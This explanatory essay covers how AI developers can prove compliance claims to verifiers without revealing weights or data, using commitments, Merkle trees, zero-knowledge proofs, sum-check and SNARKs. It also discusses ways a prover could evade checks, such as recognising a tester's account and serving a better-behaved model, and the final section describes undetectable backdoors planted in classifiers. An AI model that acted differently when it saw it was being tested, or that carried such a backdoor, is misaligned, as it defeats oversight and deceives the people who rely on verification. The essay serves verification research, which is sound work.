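# Verification without disclosure: proving properties of AI systems and data to a verifier

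## Checking a declaration without seeing the secrets behind it

Verification means checking whether a party follows the rules it has accepted. In AI, that party may be a company that sells access to a model or a state that has agreed to limit what its data centres do. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. These aims conflict because the best evidence about an AI system is usually the material its owner most wants to hide.

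A model's weights are the most important of these secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls them the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the much shorter computation in which the finished model answers a user. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, but the resulting weights are a file of perhaps a few terabytes, and a thief who copies the file has the model.

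Other secrets are not held in a single file that a developer can lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods and design know-how that make one developer's models better than another's, and finds that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a competitor can gain that much from answers alone, a developer has good reason to worry about what an inspector might learn on site.

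Letting inspectors in would not be enough to check a declaration. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about the computations it is running without an array of tools. Testing the public product is not enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that such tests miss any system the developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester's account and answer with a better-behaved model. And a model's answers do not reveal its training history, which the rule may be about.

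The verifier may also need to keep its test questions secret, for two reasons that Harack (2026) gives in *AI Verification*. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge, so sharing the questions would spread it. A developer that knows the questions can also train a model to pass the test without removing the behaviour that the rule targets. But if the questions are hidden, the developer may worry that a hostile "test" could be used to steal the model. Baker and colleagues answer that the developer can limit a test's output without reading its contents. A test program that can only output "pass" or "fail" leaks one bit per run, and it can also block any test that tries to read individual weights. The output limit has to be tight because even a few kilobytes, though too small to hold a large model, could reveal an algorithm.

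### Correct and complete

The *prover* holds the secrets and makes the claims, and the *verifier* checks them. The prover's statement of what it has and what it did is its *declaration*. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations declare which large computing clusters they own and what they used them for. Declarations of use are far more sensitive than declarations of ownership because they include the weights, training data and code. The prover would therefore make them in protected form, for instance by loading them into a machine that both sides have secured and that releases only the result of a check.

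A declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that the prover had to declare. (This differs from the completeness of a proof system in cryptography.) Nuclear inspectors used these terms long before anyone applied them to AI. The verifier checks correctness by comparing listed items with their descriptions, but to check completeness it has to look for items missing from the list.

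Baker and colleagues found the pair insufficient for rules on AI, since a prover can be perfectly truthful and still break a rule. It might openly declare a dataset that contains forbidden material and hope that nobody looks closely. They therefore divide the verifier's task into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the prover really did the declared work, as declared.
- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
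- 2.A: the data centres that the verifier knows about did no large undeclared work.
- 2.B: the prover has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips, that it could use for a violation.

In principle, the four subgoals together cover every large use of computing power. If the prover did not declare a use, it ran either in a known data centre, which 2.A rules out, or in a hidden one, which 2.B rules out. If the prover did declare it, 1.A establishes that the description is accurate, and 1.B establishes that the work described obeys the rules. In practice, a verifier can establish each subgoal only with some probability, so the conclusion is also probabilistic.

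"Large" here means roughly as much computing as several thousand top-end AI chips perform in a few months. Smaller activities fall outside the scheme. This spares ordinary computer owners from intrusion, but Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, from features built into chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which could in principle serve all four subgoals.

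*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem differently, into three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. The first two correspond closely to 2.B and 2.A, respectively. The third combines 1.A and 1.B, because a test result is worthless if it belongs to another model. Separating 1.A from 1.B is useful when the evidence for one is much better than the evidence for the other, which is often the case.

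### One developer, four claims

Suppose that a developer declares the following:

- (a) The model it serves to customers is the one that outside testers examined.
- (b) The model's training data contained none of the pathogen sequences on an agreed list.
- (c) The model passed an agreed test.
- (d) The developer carried out no other large training run.

Claim (a) falls under 1.A and needs nothing else, since it asserts only that a certain computation took place. It also has the clearest commercial value. Customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answers they paid for, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service could quietly substitute a cheaper model, or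 an attacker could tamper with the output on its way to the user. The claim also matters to auditors, because test results may no longer apply once a developer has modified the model, as noted in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a verification meeting that drew more than 100 researchers and engineers.

Claim (b) concerns a property of the data, so it belongs to 1.B, but it depends on 1.A because the dataset the developer presents has to be the one that produced the model. A program can scan every record of a declared dataset for the listed sequences, but not a small extra file that the developer used and did not mention. Repeating part of the training would probably not expose the file either. If there is one forbidden record among a million and the verifier checks a random one per cent, it will miss the record 99 times in 100. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that their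 methods can verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but may not be able to verify a rule about all of it.

Claim (c) concerns a test result, so it also falls under 1.B. The verifier needs to know that the right test ran on the right model and that nobody altered the score. Keeping the questions secret matters most for this claim. Even perfect verification establishes only that the model passed, not how well a pass indicates whether the model is dangerous.

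Claim (d) is a claim of absence and falls under 2.A and 2.B. No inspection of the declared model can support it. One approach is to estimate how much computing the known chips could have done, subtract what the declared work needed, and check whether the remainder would be enough for another training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such negative claims among those that specialised security hardware could one day support, though it judges that hardware strong enough for governance still needs research. The accounting also depends on the developer labelling its work honestly. A developer could describe a secret training run as a month of customer service, which would make the declaration false, so 1.A would apply as well.

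A prover that wants to cheat has to get past only one of the four checks, and a rational one chooses the check least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues infer that a regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. If the four detection rates were, to invent some figures, 95, 90, 90 and 20 per cent, the regime would catch a deliberate violator about 20 per cent of the time, and raising the first three rates to 99 would not change that.

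The weakest-subgoal argument assumes that a cheater can reach their goal about equally easily by any of the four routes. That is roughly true of a secret training run but not of claim (a). A company that wants to pass off a cheap model on its customers gains nothing from a hidden data centre, and a good check on inference protects those customers even if the other three routes stay open. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to broad bans than to narrow promises.

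It also leaves out small violations that add up, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a forbidden run needs an amount of computing *T*, and the checks for 2.A and 2.B each detect undeclared work only if it reaches *T*. A prover that does 0.6*T* in a known data centre and 0.6*T* in a hidden one finishes the run without triggering either check. Their remedy is to set both thresholds at half of *T*, so that two amounts below them sum to less than *T*. The verifier then has to detect smaller violations, which are hard to tell from noise with methods that rely on sampling and approximate measurement. Splitting the work is not always safer for the prover, though. If each half carries an independent 30 per cent risk of discovery, the overall risk is 51 per cent.

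### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Most technical schemes for checking such claims rely on a few tools from cryptography. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a *hash*, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two files with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

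A *commitment* uses a hash function *H* to fix secret data without showing them. The developer joins its data *m* to a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). It can later open the commitment by revealing *r* and *m* to a person or a sealed machine, which recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. The developer cannot swap in other data, because their hash would not match *c*. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if *m* were "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

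A commitment helps the verifier mostly because of when it is made. In *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking AI training, the provider posts commitments to its evidence before a random draw selects which stretches of the training the checkers will examine. The provider doesn't know which parts will be selected when it commits, and it can't change them after the draw. In Shavit's earlier proposal, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software on the chips would save snapshots of the weights during training and send hashes of them to a server that the verifier trusts.

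A developer can open part of a commitment without revealing everything. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains. To show that one record out of a million belongs to the tree, the developer reveals that record and about 20 hashes, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. Anchuri and colleagues apply this method to inference by having the prover commit to the intermediate values of a computation and then open a small number of them.

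A commitment prevents later changes to the data, but it doesn't make the data true. A developer can commit to a doctored dataset as easily as to a genuine one, and in claim (b) the verifier would then have firm evidence about the wrong file. A commitment also reveals nothing about files the developer never committed to. Linking the committed data to the real model requires separate evidence.

A *digital signature* ties a message to its sender. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the message is true, so its value as evidence depends on who holds the key. If the developer holds it, a signature under claim (a) shows only that the developer made the claim, which it cannot later deny. If the key is inside a chip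 and the chip's owner cannot read it, the chip can sign a record of the program it ran, and the verifier then relies on the chip and its maker. Anthropic is working towards a method that would not require trusting the developer, the chip or the chip's maker. The provider would commit to a model once, and each response would then come with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it.

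### Kinds of evidence

The evidence that such methods work comes in several kinds, which support different conclusions. A theorem covers every possible cheat that fits its assumptions, but cannot establish that a real data centre meets them. A prototype shows that a method ran on a model of a given size with given resources, but not how well it would work against a determined attacker or on a much larger model. Design studies can find that no known obstacle is fatal. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but still expect cheats to get around the hardware until research makes substantial progress. Past arms inspections involved real adversaries and show what states were willing to accept, but the record omits violations that nobody discovered. An observed audit of an AI company is the closest to present practice, but it establishes only what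 one developer allowed one auditor to see, and the developer usually had a say in choosing the auditor.

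## How a proof can reveal nothing except that a claim is true

A developer can prove a fact about committed data by opening the commitment, but this shows the verifier the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a claim about the hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* after observing that an ordinary proof usually reveals more than the fact it proves. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network allows a round trip through every town exactly once is to show the route, but then the verifier learns the route as well as the fact that one exists.

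A proof can instead be a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. One example uses squares in arithmetic modulo 15, which keeps only the remainder after division by 15. There, 4 is a square because 2 × 2 = 4, but 2 is not, because no whole number squared leaves a remainder of 2. If the modulus is hundreds of digits long and its factors are secret, it can be very hard to tell whether a number is a square.

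Suppose a prover claims that a number *y* is not a square, and is able to tell whether a number is a square. The verifier secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the verifier sends the prover a random square. If it lands tails, the verifier sends a random square multiplied by *y*. The prover then has to say which kind of number it received. If *y* is not a square, the prover can always tell, because only the first kind is a square. If *y* is a square, both kinds look the same and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

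### The three requirements

A zero-knowledge proof has to meet three requirements:

- If the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier almost always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the verifier almost never accepts, whatever the prover does. This is *soundness*.
- The verifier could have produced everything it saw in the exchange alone, in a reasonable time, knowing only that the claim is true.

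The third requirement defines "the verifier learned nothing" precisely enough to prove it. A cryptographer writes a program, called a *simulator*, that produces made-up records of the exchange without access to the prover's secret. If no efficient test can distinguish the made-up records from real ones, a real record cannot help the verifier compute anything it couldn't have computed before.

In the example with squares, an honest verifier learns nothing, because it flipped the coin and already knows the right answer. But a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 instead. The prover's answer would reveal whether 42 is a square, which the verifier may have had no way to find out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore required the simulation to work for every strategy the verifier might use, and gave a more elaborate protocol that meets this standard. A developer whose verifier is a rival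 state needs this stronger guarantee, because it cannot count on the verifier to ask only the agreed questions.

### Three colours and ten edges

The best-known zero-knowledge proof is about colouring a graph, which is a set of points with lines, or edges, joining some of them. The prover claims to know a way of giving each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Some graphs have no such colouring: four points that are all joined to one another need four colours. For a large graph a colouring can be very hard to find, though anyone can check one quickly. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), described the proof with locked boxes. Each round has four steps:

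1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that every red point might become blue and every blue point green. It puts each point's new colour in a locked box and sends the verifier all the boxes.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that they hold two different colours.

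Over a network, commitments replace the boxes because they keep a value secret and unchangeable. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) calls these properties *hiding* and *binding*.

Suppose the graph has 10 edges and no valid colouring. Whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one edge must fail the check, so the verifier picks a failing edge with probability at least 1/10. A cheating prover therefore escapes detection with probability at most 0.9 in one round, 0.35 over ten rounds, and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, over 100 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe *m*² rounds for a graph with *m* edges, which here is 100.

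An honest prover reveals nothing in these rounds. Each time, the verifier sees two different colours in random order. The prover reshuffles the colours for every round, so the red in one round has no connection with the red in the next. Without the shuffle, the verifier could assemble the whole colouring edge by edge.

The simulator for this protocol picks an edge in advance, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and fills all the other boxes with arbitrary values. If the verifier picks that edge, the simulator keeps the round. Otherwise it erases the attempt and starts the round again. For a graph with 10 edges, each round takes about ten attempts on average. The finished record looks like a real one, although the simulator never had a colouring. A cheating prover can't erase failed attempts in this way, because the verifier has already seen the failure and rejected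 the claim.

### Why one puzzle covers every checkable claim

The graph-colouring protocol covers every claim whose evidence a computer can check efficiently, including such claims about an AI company. In the early 1970s, computer scientists showed how to translate any such claim into a colouring puzzle. A program that checks evidence consists of a long list of elementary logical steps. For each step, the translation adds a small cluster of points and edges that has a valid colouring only if the step is correct. The complete graph then has a three-colouring exactly when there is evidence that would pass the check.

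Goldreich and colleagues observed that the standard method of translation also turns the evidence itself into a colouring, so a prover that already has the evidence needs only ordinary computing power. Their result assumes that secure encryption exists.

A prover might claim that a committed dataset contains none of the pathogen sequences on an agreed list. The evidence is the dataset and the random number used in the commitment. To check the claim, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the published commitment and scans every record for the listed sequences. These steps are all mechanical, so the prover can carry out the whole check in zero knowledge, and the verifier never sees a record. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that the result does not extend to every claim whose check relies on something outside the computation, such as a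 doctor's judgement or a laboratory test.

The colouring protocol shows that such proofs exist, but it is far too slow for large computations. For a graph with a billion edges, the verifier would need more than ten billion rounds to reduce a cheating prover's chance of success to 0.00003, and in every round the prover would have to send a fresh commitment for every point.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

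Faster methods use random tests, which can expose a wrong answer with much less work than computing the right one. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a classic example in 1977 for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims that it is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

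The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, say *r* = (1, 1), and multiplies in the order that needs less arithmetic. *B* times *r* is (11, 15), and *A* times that is (41, 93). *C* times *r* is (41, 94). The results differ, so *C* is wrong. If the verifier had picked *r* = (1, 0), both results would have been (19, 43) and it would have missed the error, because the zero cancels the column that contains it. Two of the four possible choices of *r* catch this error. For a wrong product of any size, at least half of the choices do, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million. The verifier can also draw the numbers in *r* from a million values instead of two, and then a single test is about as reliable as those 20.

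Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes 300 million. But the verifier needs all three matrices to run the test, and when the prover is an AI developer, one of them contains the secret weights.

*Sum-check*, a protocol from around 1990, removes the need to hold all the numbers. It applies because every entry in a matrix product is a sum, so a claim about one layer of a network is a claim about a very large sum. The sum 3 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 13 is enough to show the method. If its terms are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* + 3*xy* gives each term when *x* and *y* are the two digits of its label. The formula can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as *x* = 7, and the verifier uses those values to test the prover.

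In the first round, the prover adds up the terms for both values of *y*, keeps *x* as a variable, and sends the result, 4 + 5*x*. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 4 and 9, add up to 13. It then picks a random *x*, say 7. The prover now has to prove a smaller claim, that *g*(7, 0) and *g*(7, 1) add up to 4 + 5 × 7 = 39. In the second round, it sends *g*(7, *y*) = 10 + 19*y*, and the verifier checks that 10 + 29 = 39. Finally, the verifier picks a random *y*, say 2, computes *g*(7, 2) itself, and checks that the result equals 10 + 19 × 2 = 48.

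If the prover had claimed a total of 14, it would have had to send a false line in the first round, such as 4 + 6*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false line almost certainly gives a false value, here 46 instead of 39. The prover then has to support 46 with another false line in the next round, and the verifier's calculation at the end exposes the lie. If the verifier draws its numbers from a billion values, the chance that a false line gives the true value is at most one in a billion per round. Each extra round doubles the number of terms the protocol can handle, so 30 rounds cover a sum of about a billion terms.

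For a neural network, the prover first rounds the network's numbers to whole numbers, and the prover and verifier then work backwards from the output. Sum-check reduces a claim about the last layer's output to two claims, one about a random point in that layer's weights and one about a random point in the previous layer's output. They repeat this until they reach the user's input, which the verifier knows. The simple steps between matrix products, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need separate checks. The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) includes a version of sum-check built for matrix products, in which the prover does not have to send the product itself, as it would in Freivalds' test.

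The verifier still needs the values at random points in the weights, which it cannot compute itself. The prover supplies them with a *polynomial commitment*, which fixes a formula and later lets the prover show the formula's value at one point without revealing the formula.

A proof that is easy to check can still leak information. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) explains that the ordinary protocol reveals partial sums. In the example above, the verifier could tell from the message 4 + 5*x* that the first two terms add up to 4 and the last two to 9. To hide the partial sums, the prover can add a random formula that it has committed to in advance, so that its messages look random.

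### From a conversation to a short published proof

All of these protocols need a verifier who is present to ask questions. A zero-knowledge exchange also convinces only the verifier who took part, because a simulator could have produced the same record. For a regulator it would be more useful to have a file that anyone can check at any time. The *Fiat–Shamir* method, named after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, produces one by replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash. For the colouring protocol it works like this:

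1. The prover makes the commitments for all the rounds at once.
2. It hashes them together and uses the result to determine which edge to open in each round.
3. It opens those edges and publishes the commitments and the openings.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash, confirm that the prover opened the right edges, and check the colours.

The prover cannot control the choice of edges, because any change to the commitments changes the hash unpredictably. But it can keep trying in private until a cheat succeeds. For the graph with 10 edges, a cheat that succeeds with probability 0.00003 would take about 38,000 attempts on average, which a laptop can easily make. Designers therefore aim for a probability of around 2 to the power of −128, which for this graph takes 843 rounds. The prover must also commit to all the rounds before computing the hash. If it could hash one round at a time, it could redo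 each round until the chosen edge didn't expose the cheat, and it would get through 100 rounds in about 111 attempts.

Most practical systems combine these ideas in a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Thaler explains the name word by word. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that it is a single message from the prover. An "argument" is weaker than a strict proof because convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power. "Of knowledge" means roughly that the prover must know the evidence for the claim, not just that the evidence must exist. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than 256-bit hashes, so at least two inputs must have the same hash, but anyone can prove this without knowing such a pair.

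To build a SNARK from sum-check, the prover writes the computation as arithmetic and commits to its secret inputs and intermediate values. Sum-check reduces the computation to claims about a few random points, and the polynomial commitment supplies the values at those points. Fiat–Shamir then removes the need for the prover and verifier to interact. If the prover also masks its messages so that they leak nothing, the result is a *zk-SNARK*.

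Some designs need a *trusted setup*, in which a third party, or several parties jointly, generates public data that everyone will use. If those who ran the setup kept the secret numbers behind that data, they could forge proofs, so two rival states would have to agree on who runs it. Other designs need no setup. With either kind, the prover has to do a lot of computation. According to Thaler, a naive implementation of the early theory would have taken a prover trillions of years even for a very short computation. Improvements since the early 2010s have made general-purpose proofs practical for simple statements, but the prover's work is still heavy and grows with the size of the computation being proved, which matters a great deal for AI models.

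### Opening one record out of eight

If the prover is willing to reveal a few records but wants to hide the rest, it needs only hashes. This is called *selective disclosure*, and it is usually done with a Merkle tree. For eight records, the prover first hashes each one to get *h*1 to *h*8. It hashes these in pairs to get *h*12, *h*34, *h*56 and *h*78, then hashes those in pairs to get *h*1234 and *h*5678. Finally, it hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root, which it publishes.

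To open record 3, the prover sends the record and three hashes: *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678. The verifier then rebuilds the path to the root:

| Step | The verifier hashes | and gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | record 3 | *h*3 |
| 2 | *h*3 with *h*4 | *h*34 |
| 3 | *h*12 with *h*34 | *h*1234 |
| 4 | *h*1234 with *h*5678 | the root |

If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the prover published the root. A substitute record would give a different *h*3 and therefore a different root.

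Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the opening leaks information besides the record. The order in which the verifier combines the hashes reveals that this is the third record, and the number of steps reveals roughly how many records there are. The verifier also receives *h*4, the hash of a hidden record. If record 4 is a date of birth, the verifier can find it by hashing the dates in the last 120 years, about 44,000 in total, until one matches *h*4, unless the prover added a random number to each record, as in a commitment. The other two hashes are harder to attack because the verifier would have to guess several hidden records at once.

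The root is stronger evidence when someone other than the prover vouches for the records. A government could put a citizen's details in such a tree, including a record that reads "over 18: yes", and sign the root. The citizen then has a *credential*. To enter a website for adults, they show that record with its three hashes, the root and the signature, without revealing their name or date of birth.

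But the citizen shows the same root and signature at every visit, so two websites can tell that they had the same visitor by comparing their records. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by letting the citizen prove that they hold a credential with a valid government signature and a date of birth at least 18 years ago, without showing the signature or the date. Google has built a software library, Longfellow, for such proofs. In *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*, Shelat (2026) announced in September that Google was handing the library to an alliance under that foundation so that it would no longer depend on a single vendor.

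### A proof about a withheld quantum circuit

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI used a zero-knowledge proof to support a scientific result while withholding the evidence. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. How soon that happens depends partly on how large the computer must be. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported quantum circuits that would do it with roughly a tenth of the resources of the best previous ones, but they judged the circuits unsafe to publish. Publishing only the resource estimates was also risky. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company's announcement, Babbush and Neven (2026) argued that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an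 attack on a currency, since its value depends on public confidence.

The proof established a narrow claim, that Google possessed a circuit, with a particular SHA-256 hash, that performs one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. The smaller of two circuits needed at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million of the gates that dominate the running time. The gate count for the full attack follows from known formulas. The attack takes 28 such additions, each with table lookups that add about 197,000 gates, for a total of about 81 million, within the 90 million that the paper reports.

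The proof that the circuit works relies on the same arithmetic as the colouring protocol. The circuit gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs. If it were wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99 to the power of 9,024, or about 2 to the power of −130. An error rate of 1 per cent or less does little harm to the attack. The researchers used the Fiat–Shamir method to generate the test inputs from the secret circuit, so they could not pick easy ones.

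Babbush and colleagues then ran the testing program in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that imitates an ordinary processor and proves that it ran a given program correctly. The machine's proofs were not yet zero-knowledge, so the researchers wrapped the final one in a zk-SNARK called Groth16. They note the irony that Groth16 depends on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could one day forge this proof.

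Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security firm exploited bugs in the testing program to produce a valid proof of a false claim. Google has since fixed the bugs, but anyone who relies on such a proof still has to trust the software as well as the mathematics.

About two months after Google withheld its circuit design, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a full design that uses about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the resource-intensive gates. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open challenge to improve such circuits, had reached 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, both below Google's figures.

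The proof had not leaked the circuit. Gidney (2026), one of the Google researchers, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team's earlier papers already contained the key ideas and that Schrottenloher had put them together. Gidney also blames the announcement. It drew attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help others find it. It also revealed who had the secret, and therefore who could be threatened for it. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the claim, and here the claim was useful to rivals. Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to follow their example, but Gidney now thinks that researchers should publish such results openly.

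## Theorems on what cannot be proved in secret

The general method for zero-knowledge proofs needs a program that can check the evidence from start to finish, but some checks also need answers from outside the program. Chiesa and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an employer wants to know whether an AI system was right to call an employee fit to work at heights. The answer depends on a physician's judgement of the employee's medical records, which the employer should not see. In the second, a company wants evidence that an AI-designed drug molecule has the promised properties. This takes a laboratory test, and the company should not learn the molecule's structure.

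Computer scientists call such a source an *oracle*. A program can send it a question and use the answer, but cannot see how the source arrived at it. The colouring puzzle does not work here because nobody can write out a physician's judgement as a list of logical steps. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no other general method works, even if the verifier is allowed to run for much longer than the check itself takes. Their theorem also holds for a weaker kind of secrecy than zero knowledge, in which the verifier may learn a good deal about the secret but cannot recover all of it.

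### A table with one row for each possible secret

The proof uses a huge table of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as a molecule, and each column stands for a test. A 0 means that the molecule passed the test. The outside source fills the table at random, and anyone can look up an entry by naming its row and column. The prover claims that at least one row contains only zeros, and its secret is the location of such a row.

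With three tests there are eight rows, and each has a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros. With 100 tests there are 2¹⁰⁰ rows, each with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance. A table of either size has one all-zero row on average, and the larger table has none about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody can find an all-zero row in the larger table by searching, but checking a given row takes only 100 look-ups.

Suppose that a protocol reliably convinces the verifier of true claims and exposes false ones. A cheat could try to exploit it when the table has no all-zero row:

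1. The cheat picks a row at random, say row 5.
2. It runs the honest prover's program with row 5 as the secret. Whenever the program looks up an entry in that row, the cheat gives it a 0 instead of the real answer.
3. It passes the program's messages to the verifier, which looks up entries in the real table.

The program sends the same messages as it would if row 5 really were all zeros. In that case the verifier would have to accept, but here it has to reject. The two situations differ only in row 5, so a verifier that never looks there cannot tell them apart and will give the wrong verdict in one of them. A reliable verifier therefore has to look up an entry in row 5, which requires naming the secret row.

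In such a protocol, the verifier may reject a true claim, accept a false one, or learn enough to recover the secret. Chiesa and colleagues show that for a large table the probabilities of these three failures add up to at least 0.36, so they cannot all be small.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every check, but some individual checks may still be possible. The entries in the table are independent coin flips, whereas similar molecules often behave alike, so a real verifier might learn something useful from tests on other molecules. The obstacle is still realistic, because a business partner cannot repeat a laboratory test without a sample, and a chemist can work out the structure from the sample.

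Spot checks can also reveal the secret. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives fast methods for checking *robust* computations, whose results stay the same whenever a small fraction of the outside answers change. The verifier has to look up only a few answers, but it sees the questions that go with them, and even one question may contain the whole secret.

### Adding a second AI system

In a *debate*, one AI system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge with less time or ability decides. Researchers proposed this to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. If one of the two systems is honest, the judge can quickly check some claims that no single prover could prove quickly.

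Debate does not solve the secrecy problem. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, the judge can run a copy of the attacker itself. The judge and attacker are then a single verifier facing a single prover, so the table argument applies. This step assumes the attacker runs in a reasonable time, so the theorem does not cover debates in which the attacker needs unlimited computing power.

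### Letting the outside source sign its answers

In the table argument, the verifier can confirm an answer only by asking the question itself. Chiesa and colleagues remove this obstacle by having the outside source sign each question together with its answer. For the drug molecule, the procedure would be:

1. The developer has a laboratory carry out the tests, and the laboratory signs each result.
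2. The developer runs the agreed check on the results and keeps a record of the questions, answers and signatures.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a record for which the check succeeds and every signature is valid.

The third step is an ordinary computation, so the general method covers it. The verifier needs only the laboratory's public key and never contacts the laboratory about the molecule. To prove a false claim, the developer would have to forge a signature on an answer the laboratory never gave. The method works for every check that uses an outside source, provided that secure hash functions exist, and it requires little work from the verifier.

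The laboratory that signs the answers sees every question, so it learns the secret, and the developer has to trust it not to pass the questions on. The verifier has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and guard its key. Two rival states would need a laboratory that both accept. If the source is a database or another program, sealed hardware could do the signing. If the source is a physician, the signature does not show whether the physician answered carefully.

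The theorem does not restrict the developer's claim (a), because whether a given model produced a given answer is purely a matter of computation. It does not restrict (b) either, as long as the rule is a fixed list of pathogen sequences. If the rule instead banned any data that a biologist would consider dangerous, the biologist would be an outside source. Whether the theorem restricts (c) depends on how the test is marked. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but experts judging the model's answers would have to sign their marks, and they would see the answers. The theorem does not apply to (d), which is not about the committed data.

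### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A proof that a model passed a test establishes nothing about inputs outside the test. The model may contain a *backdoor*, a planted flaw that someone with a secret key can trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company can use the key to make the model approve any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

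"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The first concerns testers who can only send the model inputs and see its answers. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that these testers cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

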